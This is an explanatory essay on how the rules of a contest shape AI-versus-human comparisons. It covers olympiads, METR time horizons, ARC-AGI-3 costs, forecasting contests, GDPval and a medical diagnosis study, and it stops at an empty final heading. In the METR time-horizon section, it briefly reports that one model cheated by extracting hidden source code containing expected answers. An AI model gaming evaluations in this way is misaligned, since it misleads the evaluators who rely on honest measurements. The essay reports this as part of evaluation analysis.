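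Contestants receive no scores while they work, so the formula for repeated attempts applies differently. An AI system can write fifty proofs in private, but it must choose which one to submit without help from a judge. If it cannot recognise a correct proof, the extra attempts do not help.

In 2024, Google's systems scored 28 points, a silver-medal score, but spent two to three days on the problems, while students had nine hours in total. So much extra time rules out the claim that the systems performed at a silver-medal level under the olympiad's conditions, but it doesn't make their proofs any less correct.

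In 2025, Google's Gemini Deep Think and an OpenAI model each solved five of the six International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) problems within the students' time limit, scoring 35 points. According to Willison, neither used tools. The main uncertainty was the grading. *Google DeepMind Achieves Official Gold at IMO 2025, Scores 35 Points* (2025), a personal blog post, calls Google's medal official and reports that three former IMO medallists graded OpenAI's proofs. Particle.news' *Google and OpenAI Claim Unofficial Gold at Math Olympiad, Prompting Benchmarking Debate* reports that the organisers called both results unofficial and did not endorse them.

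*IMO 2025* (2025), a participant's account, may explain some of the disagreement. It argues that consulting a few individual coordinators is very different from sending proofs through the olympiad's own grading process. On that view, a company could truthfully say that IMO coordinators had checked its proofs but would mislead people by calling them "officially graded". The account also calls for an arbiter outside the companies to set and publish the conditions.

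Both systems scored exactly at the gold-medal threshold, so each would have received silver if a stricter grader had taken off a single point. The medals depended on the grading more than usual. The claim that the systems could prove most of the year's problems depended on it much less, because losing a point for a small gap would not make a proof worthless. Other mathematicians can also check a proof once a company publishes it.

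Grading was less of a problem in 2026. GMA News' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top math contest* reports that systems from the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu each scored 42 out of 42. After the students had taken the exam, the companies received the problems, answered them within a time limit and sent their proofs to the organisers for marking. Xiaohongshu said the rules strictly prohibited human intervention.

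If that time limit was longer than the students' nine hours, the scores would not support a claim about equal speed. The late start matters less, provided that nobody passed solutions to the companies in the meantime. A perfect score also can't show that either system was better than the seven students, out of 666, who also scored 42.

The investor Deedy Das gave the same problems to four other AI models and said on LinkedIn that all of them scored 42. His test lacked the organisers' controls, so it is weaker evidence about any one model than the official scores are, but it makes those scores less surprising.

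Some organisers now rank AI systems separately from human contestants. At the 2026 International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence, IOAI (2026) scaled the AI systems' scores against the best AI result on each task and awarded medals by rank among the AI entries. A system could therefore win gold even if every AI entry scored below the students. IOAI's *AI Model Track* also let organisations enter several models, at €25,000 for each additional place, so a company could buy more chances at a medal.

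## Who gains when both sides get more time or money?

OpenAI's model led for most of AtCoder's ten-hour Heuristic final in 2025, but the human competitor Psyho overtook it by the end. With an earlier deadline, the model might well have won. A contest with a single time limit measures only one point on each side's performance curve, which plots score against the time, money or computing power allowed.

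In RE-Bench, a 2024 comparison of AI models with human experts, the models did better under short time limits and the experts under long ones. Newer models can use much more time, though they gain more on some kinds of task than on others. Comparing the two sides by cost instead of time can also change which side wins.

### How the time limit can decide the result

Suppose a person and a program work on the same open-ended problem, and the organiser records the best score each has reached. The scores here are invented.

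| Time allowed | Program | Person | Headline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 36 | 12 | Program scores three times as much as person |
| 8 hours | 50 | 50 | Person and program tie |
| 32 hours | 58 | 78 | Person wins by 20 points |

All three headlines would be accurate. The program produces a working solution within minutes but soon stops finding improvements. The person spends most of the first two hours understanding the problem, then keeps building on what they have learned. A two-hour contest alone would not show that the person later overtakes the program.

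Extra time doesn't always favour the person. Fan Hui did worse against AlphaGo in the slow games than in the fast ones, though that may have been chance.

Which of two AI models does better can also depend on how much time they get. *ScienceIDE* (2026) tested agents, which are AI models that use tools to work through a task in many steps, on scientific problems. After ten minutes, OpenAI's Astra had solved 49.6% of the problems and Anthropic's Fable had solved 25.9%. Fable overtook Astra at about 31 minutes. Between 20 and 60 minutes, Fable gained 11.8 percentage points and Astra gained 2.0.

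The researchers read those curves from one-hour runs and did not repeat the test with shorter limits, which might have changed the results. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a test of engineering work, varied the time limit stated to Claude Opus 5.5 while keeping the task and tools the same. The stated limit could change an agent's result even if the agent never reached it, because it affected how the agent planned its work. People presumably plan around limits too, since someone with ten minutes left will avoid a method that takes an hour. Separate runs at each limit therefore give the most reliable curve.

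### RE-Bench and longer budgets since 2024

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, built RE-Bench from seven difficult tasks in machine-learning research engineering. AI agents outperformed human experts when both had two hours per task, but the experts did better when both had more time. In the longer comparisons, METR divided the agents' time among several attempts, so their results also depended on how the time was divided.

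Later tests give mixed evidence on how best to divide a time budget. In *OWE-Bench*, two shorter runs never beat one full-length run, which led by 13 points on training a model but only tied on page layout. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) tested two other models on machine-learning tasks with six hours in total. Combining several runs worked about as well when each was limited to three hours as when they could run longer. An organiser who divides the time badly could make agents look worse at long budgets than they are.

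Some agents gain a lot from more time. In *AutoDataBench* (2026), agents had to write tasks of suitable difficulty for training another model. Kimi K3 scored 0.184 with 45 minutes and 0.541 with 180 minutes. The agent could learn how hard its drafts were only by trying them on the other model, and it could use the extra time to do this and adjust them.

The evidence that more time helps is weaker for open-ended research. *Into the Unknown* (2026) compared 135 submissions from nine agents and found no sign that longer runs produced better work. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the longest median run, at 19.5 hours, but met about 53% of the criteria specific to each research direction, among the lowest shares. The comparison largely reflects differences between the agents, so it doesn't show that extra time was useless. Giving the same agent different time limits would be a better test.

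Agents may also leave much of a large budget unspent. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two long research runs that each used less than half of the money budgeted for model use. One agent declared its project finished seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own automated reviewer had rejected the paper. A person might have spent those hours improving it.

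AtCoder's Heuristic finals provide a more direct comparison with people. In the 2025 final, Psyho caught up with OpenAI's model within ten hours. If his guess about the 2026 final was right, people would have needed days to catch up in that one. But each final had only one problem, and the problems were different.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people need, that a model completes with a given probability. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, calculated it as follows:

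1. METR timed professionals with relevant skills but no previous knowledge of the particular task. They had about five years of experience on average. The tasks took people anywhere from about a second to 30 hours. Choosing the right file from a list takes seconds, for example, and speeding up a program that simulates financial trading takes about eight hours.
2. The length of a task was the geometric mean of the successful times. If two people succeeded in one hour and four hours, the length would be √(1 × 4) = 2 hours. The researchers estimated the lengths of 21 of the 169 tasks themselves and counted every RE-Bench task as eight hours.
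3. Each model attempted each task about eight times. On RE-Bench, an attempt succeeded if it reached the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours.
4. The researchers fitted a curve to each model's successes and failures.

The curve has the same shape as the Elo formula, with the task in place of an opponent. If a task takes people t hours, the model's probability of success is

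p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the 50% time horizon and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is one half. With a horizon of two hours and β = 1, a model would complete 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon for 80% success was four to six times shorter than the one for 50%.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent works for two hours. METR also checks whether each model had a large enough budget for tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. The horizon therefore indicates which tasks an agent can complete with ample resources, but not whether it would be faster or cheaper than a person.

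### The latest estimates

Published time horizons have grown quickly. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues put OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes. METR's Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours by March 2026. The 95% interval for that estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, partly because the test had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. METR considered measurements above 16 hours on those tasks unreliable.

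METR published an update with longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The human lead at eight hours on RE-Bench-style problems with automatic scoring is therefore probably out of date.

The same update found weaker results on work that requires judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

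The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data and found that the estimated doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. METR averages only the times of people who succeeded. Including failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because successful times alone understate the difficulty of tasks that many people fail.

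METR (2026) found that its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated runs in which the model cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

The same proportional increase in the time a task takes humans can mean different increases in difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty hardly changes between tasks that take humans two minutes and those that take 30. Moving from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for AI than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

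### Newcomers and maintainers

The horizon also depends on whether the people being timed already know the code they have to change. Kwa and colleagues tested this on a small set of METR's own software problems. Contractors who were new to the code took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. The agents did about as well as expected from the contractors' times, and worse than expected from the maintainers' times.

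If that ratio applied to every task, a 12-hour horizon based on newcomers' times would shrink to between 40 minutes and 2.4 hours based on maintainers' times. The agent's ability would be the same, but the tasks would count as shorter. The true ratio probably varies a lot, because knowing a codebase saves little time on a self-contained puzzle but a great deal on an obscure fault in a large program. METR recommends reading a two-hour task as one that a new employee or freelancer could complete in two hours.

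An employer choosing between an agent and a freelancer can use METR's figures fairly directly, but one who already employs the maintainer should expect a much smaller benefit from the agent. Time horizons of weeks are even harder to apply to jobs, because METR's tasks are self-contained and, as METR (2026) points out, most tasks that take people months require collaboration.

Data from inside AI companies support the same conclusion. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculates that time horizons at 80% success, extrapolated from METR's measurements, are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for its internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. The extrapolations rely on a separate index of model capability, so part of the gap could come from Naam's method. But a large gap would not be surprising, because real research is less clearly specified than METR's tasks.

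### Money as a second budget

A cheap attempt can be worth more than a slightly better one. In *ScienceIDE*, Fable solved 67.1% of the tasks at an estimated $7.90 each, and Astra solved 63.1% at $3.56. Two attempts by Astra therefore cost less than one by Fable. If the attempts were independent, at least one of the two would succeed

1 − (1 − 0.631)² ≈ 86%

of the time. As in programming contests, repeated mistakes would lower that figure, and someone must be able to recognise the correct answer.

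Expert wages affect the cost of an agent's work as well as the cost of doing without it. Suppose that an expert earns $100 an hour, an agent's attempt costs $8, and the expert needs half an hour to check it. Each attempt then costs $58. If half of the attempts succeed independently, the average cost of a correct result is

58 / 0.5 = $116.

The agent is much cheaper than the expert on a task that would take the expert eight hours and cost $800. On a one-hour task, the agent's fee is only $8, but its total cost is higher than the expert's. An analyst who compared only the fee with the expert's wage would wrongly conclude that the agent was cheaper.

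ARC Prize, which runs AI benchmarks, reports cost alongside score. Its ARC-AGI-3 test consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives ARC Prize's results for two harnesses, which are programs that connect the model to the game. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The provider's harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations.

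| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% for $49,791 | 96.7% for $23,457 |
| Medium | 38.6% for $48,090 | 98.4% for $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% for $40,705 | 99.9% for $18,817 |
| Maximum | 62.7% for $26,098 | 98.6% for $17,332 |

The model's most expensive runs were among its worst. A higher reasoning setting made the whole test cheaper, presumably because the model needed fewer steps to work out the games. A chart of score against cost can therefore slope downwards, and a larger bill doesn't necessarily mean more effort.

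ARC Prize paid its human testers $115 for a 90-minute session, or about $12.78 per attempted game, plus $5 for each game they completed. People were probably much cheaper on this test, since the $18,817 that Astra's best run cost would have paid for nearly 1,500 human attempts before bonuses.

Astra nevertheless needed less experience of the games than the median successful player. With the provider's harness and the maximum setting, it used fewer actions on 96% of levels and 51.7% fewer per level on average, though thinking between moves doesn't count as an action. When the test launched, The Decoder reported a stricter human standard, the second-best of ten first-time players. Passing the median shows that Astra learned the games in fewer moves than a typical successful player, but not that it learned them more cheaply or that it needed fewer moves than the best players.

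### Equal hours, equal cost or best effort

An organiser can set the budgets in at least three ways, and each answers a different question.

- Equal hours: who produces the better result by a deadline? This suits claims about winning a timed contest. The organiser also has to state how many copies of the model may work at once.
- Equal cost: who produces more for the same money? An employer or a research funder would want to know this. The cost should include the people who prepare the task and check the answer.
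- Best effort: what can each side achieve when neither has to stop early? This suits claims about whether a system can do something at all. Google's proofs from the 2024 mathematical olympiad, which took its systems days, support a claim of this kind.

A result from one of these comparisons is weak evidence about the others. A system that solves a problem after a week of computing may be useless to someone who needs the answer tomorrow, and a system that is inexpensive to run may be unable to solve the hardest problems.

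### Can anyone equate machine time with human time?

An hour means different things for a person and a program, because a developer can run a thousand copies of a model at once. METR does not report how long agents take because this varies greatly with the computing provider and the setup. Kwa and colleagues count a month as 167 working hours because people can't work around the clock.

Even when everything is converted to money, the cost of human thought depends on the purpose of the comparison. ARC Prize also priced the electricity equivalent of a tester's brain, at 20 watts and $0.20 per kilowatt-hour, and got about 0.067 cents per game, roughly 19,000 times less than the tester's fee. The fee is more useful to someone who has to hire people, while the energy figure might interest someone studying the efficiency of brains.

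Researchers can avoid deciding how many machine hours equal a human hour by publishing whole curves. They would plot the person's score against working hours and pay, and the program's score against running time and computing cost. In the invented example, someone with an eight-hour deadline would see a tie, and someone with 32 hours would choose the person. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* already plots score against cost per task and uses lines to connect one model's results at different reasoning levels.

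Curves also show how long each side needs to reach the same score, which final scores alone do not. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) made this comparison in a pilot with people who worked alongside AI. It randomly assigned participants to Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and gave them eight hours of active work to speed up a program that trains models. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

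Measuring a whole curve takes a lot of work, since each 32-hour human result takes four working days and averaging out luck requires several people. There is also no single winner if the curves cross. But whole curves let readers choose the budget that matches their question instead of accepting the organiser's choice.

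## Who should the human side be, and what may it use?

A performance curve for people and a human baseline, meaning measured human performance on the same tasks as the model's, both depend on which people the organiser tests. In summer 2026, AI systems took the top two places in a forecasting contest open to anyone, but that same summer a team of the ten best AI forecasters finished almost level with a team of ten professional forecasters. The tools people may use also matter, since banning their normal tools can reverse a result.

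### Three comparisons that headlines merge

Suppose accountants find 60% of the errors in a company's accounts by reading them, and 90% when they also have a spreadsheet program. A model finds 75%, and accountants who use both the spreadsheet and the model find 95%. These numbers allow three comparisons.

| Comparison | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Model against unaided accountants | Model leads by 15 points | Who can do more without outside help? |
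| Model against accountants with their normal tools | Accountants lead by 15 points | Could the model replace an accountant? |
| Accountants with the model against accountants without it | Accountants with the model lead by 5 points | How much does the model help? |

Researchers call the last kind a human uplift study. They usually assign people at random to work with or without the model (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, *STREAM (ChemBio)*, 2025).

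If the organiser forbids spreadsheets, perhaps to stop people from looking up answers, the accountants' score drops from 90% to 60%, as in the first comparison, and the model wins. "AI beats accountants" would then be true of the test but misleading about accountants at work, who all have spreadsheets. The ban would be even more uneven if the model could run calculations in its own software.

The tools people normally use also change, and many professionals now use AI. A rule that lets people work as they usually do may therefore put a model on both sides, as when some grandmasters have played chess engines with an engine's help. Banning only AI keeps the two sides separate, but the human score then reflects how professionals worked a few years ago.

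### Average people, experts and teams

McCaslin and colleagues, citing *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (Wei and colleagues, 2025), point out that AI companies may describe a model as scoring "above human average" without making clear how expert the people were. On a specialised task, the average person may score close to zero, so a model could beat that average and still do the task badly.

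Even a group of experts can provide several baselines. Suppose nine experts answer the same 50 questions, and each has a 70% chance of getting any question right.

- The average expert scores about 70%.
- The highest scorer gets about 80%, purely by luck, since all nine are equally good.
- If the nine vote on each question and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time.

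A model that scores 80% beats the average expert, ties with the best one and loses to the team. Real experts differ in skill, so part of the top scorer's lead usually reflects skill. They also make some of the same mistakes, which makes voting less effective. An organiser who wants to test a model against the best expert should choose that expert based on results from other questions.

METR's comparison of newcomers and maintainers showed that experience with the particular job can matter as much as general expertise. Pay matters too, because people with nothing to gain may stop trying, as some of DeepStack's poker opponents may have done.

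For these reasons, McCaslin and colleagues propose a standard under which an AI company would report who its human participants were, how it recruited them, how it elicited their performance and how their test differed from the model's. The standard covers chemical and biological risks, but the same details would help readers judge almost any human baseline. Because it concerns only reporting, a company could meet it with a poor baseline, as long as it described that baseline honestly.

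### An open cup and a team of professionals

On the forecasting website Metaculus, people and AI systems give probabilities for future events, and the site scores them when the outcomes are known. The results of two of its competitions in summer 2026 seemed to differ on whether people or AI systems forecast better.

| | Metaculus Cup | Professionals against bots |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | Open to people and AI systems | Ten professionals chosen by Metaculus; open to AI bots |
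| Selection | The final ranking | Past record for people, results on separate questions for bots |
| Pooling | Each entrant ranked alone | Ten forecasts combined on each side |
| Result | AI systems first and second | Professionals ahead by 0.26 points per question |

AFP (2026) reported the Cup result, the first win by an AI system, in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*. The win shows that an AI system could finish above everyone who took part, but the best human forecasters may not have entered or may have spent little time on the contest. Metaculus (2026) advertises the Cup's next edition to forecasters "new and experienced", with $5,000 in prizes.

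*Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) describes an AI agent that read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for a single Cup question. A person competing for a share of $5,000 has little reason to do that much research for one question. De Neufville works with the company behind the agent, but he compares such tournament successes to exhibition results and doesn't think they prove that AI systems equal human forecasters.

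Luck may also have affected the order at the top. On August 20, AI agents held five of the first ten places. If those ten entrants had been equally good, AI agents would have taken the top two places about 22% of the time.

The other competition selected its teams more carefully. Metaculus reports that in spring 2026 it chose ten professionals, whom it calls Pros, for their forecasting records and for explaining their reasoning clearly. It ranked the bots on about 200 questions that the Pros did not answer, and the top ten became the bot team. A bot that had merely been lucky on those questions would have had no advantage on the 99 questions that counted.

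For yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' probabilities. If the event happened, the bot team's score was

100 × ln(bots' probability / Pros' probability).

If the bots gave an event a 60% chance and the Pros gave it 50%, the bots gained 18 points if it happened. If it didn't happen, the bots lost 22 points, because they had given that outcome a 40% chance and the Pros had given it 50%.

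*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the Pros led by only 0.26 points, which is like giving 50% to the outcome that occurred when the other side gives 49.87%. This small gap doesn't show that the teams were equally good, because the reported p-value of 0.935 implies a standard error of about 3.2 points. The 95% range therefore runs from a Pro lead of about 6.5 points to a bot lead of about 6. At either end of that range, one team would give 53% where the other gives 50%.

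The result does show how much the bots had improved. In the second quarter of 2025, they trailed the Pros by 20 points, as if they had given the true outcome a 41% chance when the Pros gave it 50%.

### What pooling and ranking changed

Pooling good forecasts helped the bot team, but adding many weaker ones hurt it. In summer 2026, Wilson found that a team of all 274 bots trailed the Pros by 12 points. In spring, the best single bot trailed the Pro team by 4.5 points, and the team of ten trailed by 1.25.

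Rankings of individuals favoured the people more. Nine of the ten Pros finished above every bot in spring, and four did in summer. The spring result was partly due to Metaculus ranking everyone by total points, which penalised bots that missed questions. The bot Preseen-Chestnut finished 15th because it answered only 71 of the 99 questions, but it had a higher average score than six Pros. Its average is less certain than theirs because it comes from fewer questions.

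It is also hard to say what counts as an individual. Each of Metaculus's own bots made five forecasts per question and submitted a combination of them. The Pros could also read and discuss one another's forecasts.

The Pros had three days for each question in spring, while the bots had the last hour and a half of that time. De Neufville estimates that a language model can do in half an hour what would take him a week, so the Pros' advantage in time may be smaller than it looks. The format of numerical questions favoured the bots. Some developers gained points by putting all the probability on whole numbers, which a program could do easily but a person had to draw on a screen. Metaculus changed the format when it noticed the problem.

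De Neufville also reports that top human forecasters already use AI for research. Unless the organiser forbids this, the human team's score may partly reflect a model's work, and a tie would not show how much the people contributed.

### A human score from 2024

A third comparison, ForecastBench, tests models against superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier tournaments. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that the best models had probably caught up.

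Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores came from a single exercise in 2024, so new models are compared with people who last took part two years ago. The institute has to use statistics to estimate how those people would have done on later questions. Good Judgment has a financial interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the objection is sound. Superforecasters can also use current AI tools, and the 2024 scores don't show how well they would do now.

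In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) cites ForecastBench and the Cup for the claim that AI forecasters "now equal or beat top human performance". The evidence, including Wilson's later result, fits the claim that they roughly equal top humans. The claim that they beat top humans depends mostly on the Cup, which anyone could enter, so its human entrants were not selected for skill.

### Blind grading of professional work

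OpenAI's GDPval test (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) compares models with professionals on tasks from 44 occupations. The professionals had at least four years' experience in their occupation, with an average of 14, and had to pass a video interview, a background check and a quiz. The tasks came from real work and took an expert seven hours on average, so the human side presumably had its normal tools.

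Other professionals in the same occupation then compared the unlabeled human and AI work. They judged 47.6% of the work by Claude Opus 4.1, the best model tested, to be at least as good as the professional's. That score dates from 2025, and newer models would probably do better.

Removing the labels didn't fully hide who had done the work. OpenAI's models often used long dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. A grader who noticed could have favoured or penalised the AI work. The researchers didn't edit the style because that would have changed what they were testing.

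The graders also disagreed with one another fairly often. Two of them reached the same verdict 71% of the time. Suppose that one piece of work is always better, ties don't occur, and each grader recognises the better piece with probability q, independently of the other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

q² + (1 − q)² = 0.71, which gives q ≈ 0.82.

Under those assumptions, a model whose work was better on every task would win only 82% of the comparisons. Disagreement between graders pulls every win rate towards 50%, so it would make a large lead for either side look smaller.

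GDPval compares the model's work on each task with one professional's work, not with the best that several could produce, so its human side is close to an average expert. The tasks come with full instructions and leave out work that requires talking to other people. A high score would therefore be good evidence that a model can produce certain documents as well as a professional, but weaker evidence that it could do the professional's job.

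### An estimated human score

Sometimes no human takes the same test as the model. In the *TASTE* benchmark (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), models choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. The best model, Fable 5, chose correctly 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for experienced researchers.

The researchers arrived at 77% as follows:

1. Ten people with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.
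2. The answer key came from individual researchers. It included only pairs of proposals on which a researcher felt strongly confident and gave scores at least two points apart.
3. To simulate another person's choice, the team drew one score for each proposal from researchers who had not discussed it with the first. The proposal with the higher score counted as that person's choice.
4. This simulated choice matched the answer key on 77% of 85 pairs, leaving out ties.

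The two scores could come from different people, one of whom might be a harsher marker, so Baig and colleagues think the 77% agreement figure is slightly too low. When they used only pairs where the same second researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%, but that left only 50 of the 92 pairs in the benchmark.

Fable 5 usually saw both proposals together, which the simulated person never did. When Fable 5 scored them separately, it got 58%, so the difference in format doesn't explain its 17-point deficit. Chance probably doesn't either, because the standard error is about 5 points for each score and 7 for the difference between them. The true uncertainty is somewhat larger, since the same proposals appear in several pairs.

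The meaning of the gap is less clear. Before discussion and filtering, researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. The benchmark covers the cases on which someone had a firm opinion, so 77% would overstate how well researchers agree about proposals in general. Because researchers' opinions are the answer key, the score measures how well a model predicts their preferences, and a model with better judgement than theirs would lose points whenever it disagreed with them.

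"Expert" also covers a wide range of experience. Most of the researchers whom Baig and colleagues call experts would have had too little experience to qualify as experts in GDPval. That is understandable in a young field, but readers can't tell from the word alone how much experience these researchers had.

### Novices with and without AI

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) is an uplift study that tested beginners in a biology laboratory. Experts would have been the wrong participants, however well they scored, because the question was whether AI helps people with little training carry out laboratory work that could be misused.

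The team recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks' practical experience in the main techniques. They received hourly pay and a bonus for completing the study. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before the team randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models. They then had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

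The team blocked AI tools for the internet group, including the AI summaries in search engines. Neither group could email anyone or post questions on forums. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from. Four people in the internet group later admitted they had occasionally used AI, but excluding them did not change the conclusions.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). If one more person in the AI group had finished, the rates would have been almost identical. The trial found no sign that AI helped people finish, but it can't rule out a considerable benefit. The team had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to succeed. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

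Other measures suggest that AI helped somewhat. People with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps, and 69% of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the internet group. Using data from all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.6. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

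The trial also shows why a model's test score can't replace an uplift study. The models had done well on written biology tests, but the beginners often failed to get accurate answers from them about cloning DNA. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Newer models or more practice with AI might have changed that. A repeat would also need more people. If 6.6% of people succeed without AI, it would need roughly 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that AI doubles the rate.

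## When does a win under uneven rules support a claim about ability?

The models in the biology trial had done well on written tests, yet they gave beginners little measurable help in the laboratory. Any broader claim based on a score requires extra assumptions. A claim about ability based on a machine's win over people requires at least five, and uneven rules can make any of them false. This usually weakens claims about when machines overtook people more than claims that machines were catching up.

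### Five premises

Someone who concludes from a win that a machine is better than people at something relies on all the premises in this table.

| Premise | Uneven rule that can break it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The machine won under the reported conditions | One side competes without supervision | OpenAI's online entry at the 2025 informatics olympiad |
| The claim concerns those conditions or similar ones | One side has more time, tools or information | Google's 2024 mathematics proofs, which took days |
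| The sample was large enough | One side makes many attempts and counts only the best | 10,000 submissions per problem in OpenAI's later test on the 2024 informatics problems |
| The opponents represent the group named | The organiser's selection or pay leaves out the strongest people | DeepStack's poker opponents |
| The skill carries over to the tasks named | The organiser removes tasks the machine can't do | *Jeopardy!* clues with pictures or sound |

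If a premise fails, the conclusion may still be true, but the win is no longer good evidence for it. Some premises can also fail under even rules. For example, six games of chess are too few to be good evidence under any conditions.

The last premise is the easiest to overlook, because machines can have one skill without others that usually accompany it in people. Canaan and colleagues cite the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who observed that people tend to infer general competence from a single performance. People would expect the world's best Go player to cope with a board of a different size, but most game-playing programs of the time could not do so without more training. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* adds that a model's test score may overstate what it can do elsewhere, because the questions may have been in its training data or it may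 piece together answers from similar ones.

### Microsoft's test against 21 doctors

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) is a good case for testing the premises because it describes its conditions in detail. The researchers turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into interactive exercises. A doctor or a program starts with a few sentences about a patient, then asks questions and orders tests before committing to a diagnosis. A language model with the full case file supplies the answers.

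Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, makes one language model play a panel of five doctors. One challenges the leading theory, and another looks for cheaper tests.

| | Correct diagnoses | Average cost of visits and tests per case |
|---|---|---|
| 21 doctors | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| OpenAI's o3 model alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, budget setting | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, most accurate setting | 85.5% | $7,184 |

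Nori and colleagues barred the doctors from using search engines, language models or any other online source. They did so because the original cases are online, search engines may show AI-written answers, and they wanted to measure what the doctors could do by themselves. But a language model has already been trained on a great deal of medical text, so going without reference works hurts a doctor's performance much more than the model's.

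Chance can't explain the gap. The doctors worked on the 56 most recent cases, and even if only the number of cases is counted, the standard error of a score is at most

√(0.25/56) ≈ 0.07.

The standard error of the difference between two such scores is then at most about 0.09, much smaller than the gap of at least 0.60. Memorisation is also unlikely to explain the gap, since most of those 56 cases appeared after the models' training data ended and MAI-DxO did about as well on them as on the rest.

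The choice of opponents is a bigger problem. Seventeen of the 21 doctors worked in primary care and the other four were hospital generalists. In practice they might have referred many of these patients to specialists. The system's most accurate setting combined several independent runs of the simulated panel. Nori and colleagues ask whether it should be compared with one doctor or with a hospital's whole team.

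It's also unclear how far the skill carries over to ordinary medicine. Every patient in the test had something seriously wrong, so a tendency to find disease in healthy people would not have lowered the system's score.

The result therefore supports the claim that MAI-DxO solves hard published cases far better than generalists who work alone and from memory. Textbooks and colleagues would probably have raised the doctors' score, but it would have had to quadruple to match the system's. Under fairer conditions, the system might well still have led, but probably not by the same four-to-one ratio.

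Microsoft nevertheless advertised that ratio. King and Nori (2025) put it in the first paragraph of the company's announcement, *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*. Near the end, they mentioned that the doctors had worked without textbooks or colleagues, as a way to compare the system with "raw human performance". They also wrote that MAI-DxO was more accurate and cheaper than the doctors. This is true of the budget setting, but the setting that scored 85.5% cost more than twice as much per case as the doctors did.

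TIME's headline, *Microsoft’s AI Is Better Than Doctors at Diagnosing Disease*, went further, mentioning neither hard cases nor generalists. Fortune (2025) repeated the factor of four and added that the system was trained on the American medical licensing exam. The training claim appears to be a misreading, since King and Nori mention the exam only as an older way of testing AI, and MAI-DxO prompts existing models without training them further.

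By October 2026 the factor had shrunk. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*, describes a new Microsoft tool as more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. The factor can shrink without the technology getting worse, because it is limited by the doctors' score. A perfect system is five times as accurate as doctors who score 20%, but only about 2.2 times as accurate as doctors who score 45%. The ratio depends heavily on how hard the cases are and what the doctors are allowed to use, so it is of little use for judging the system unless the doctors' score is reported with it.

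### Performance and competence

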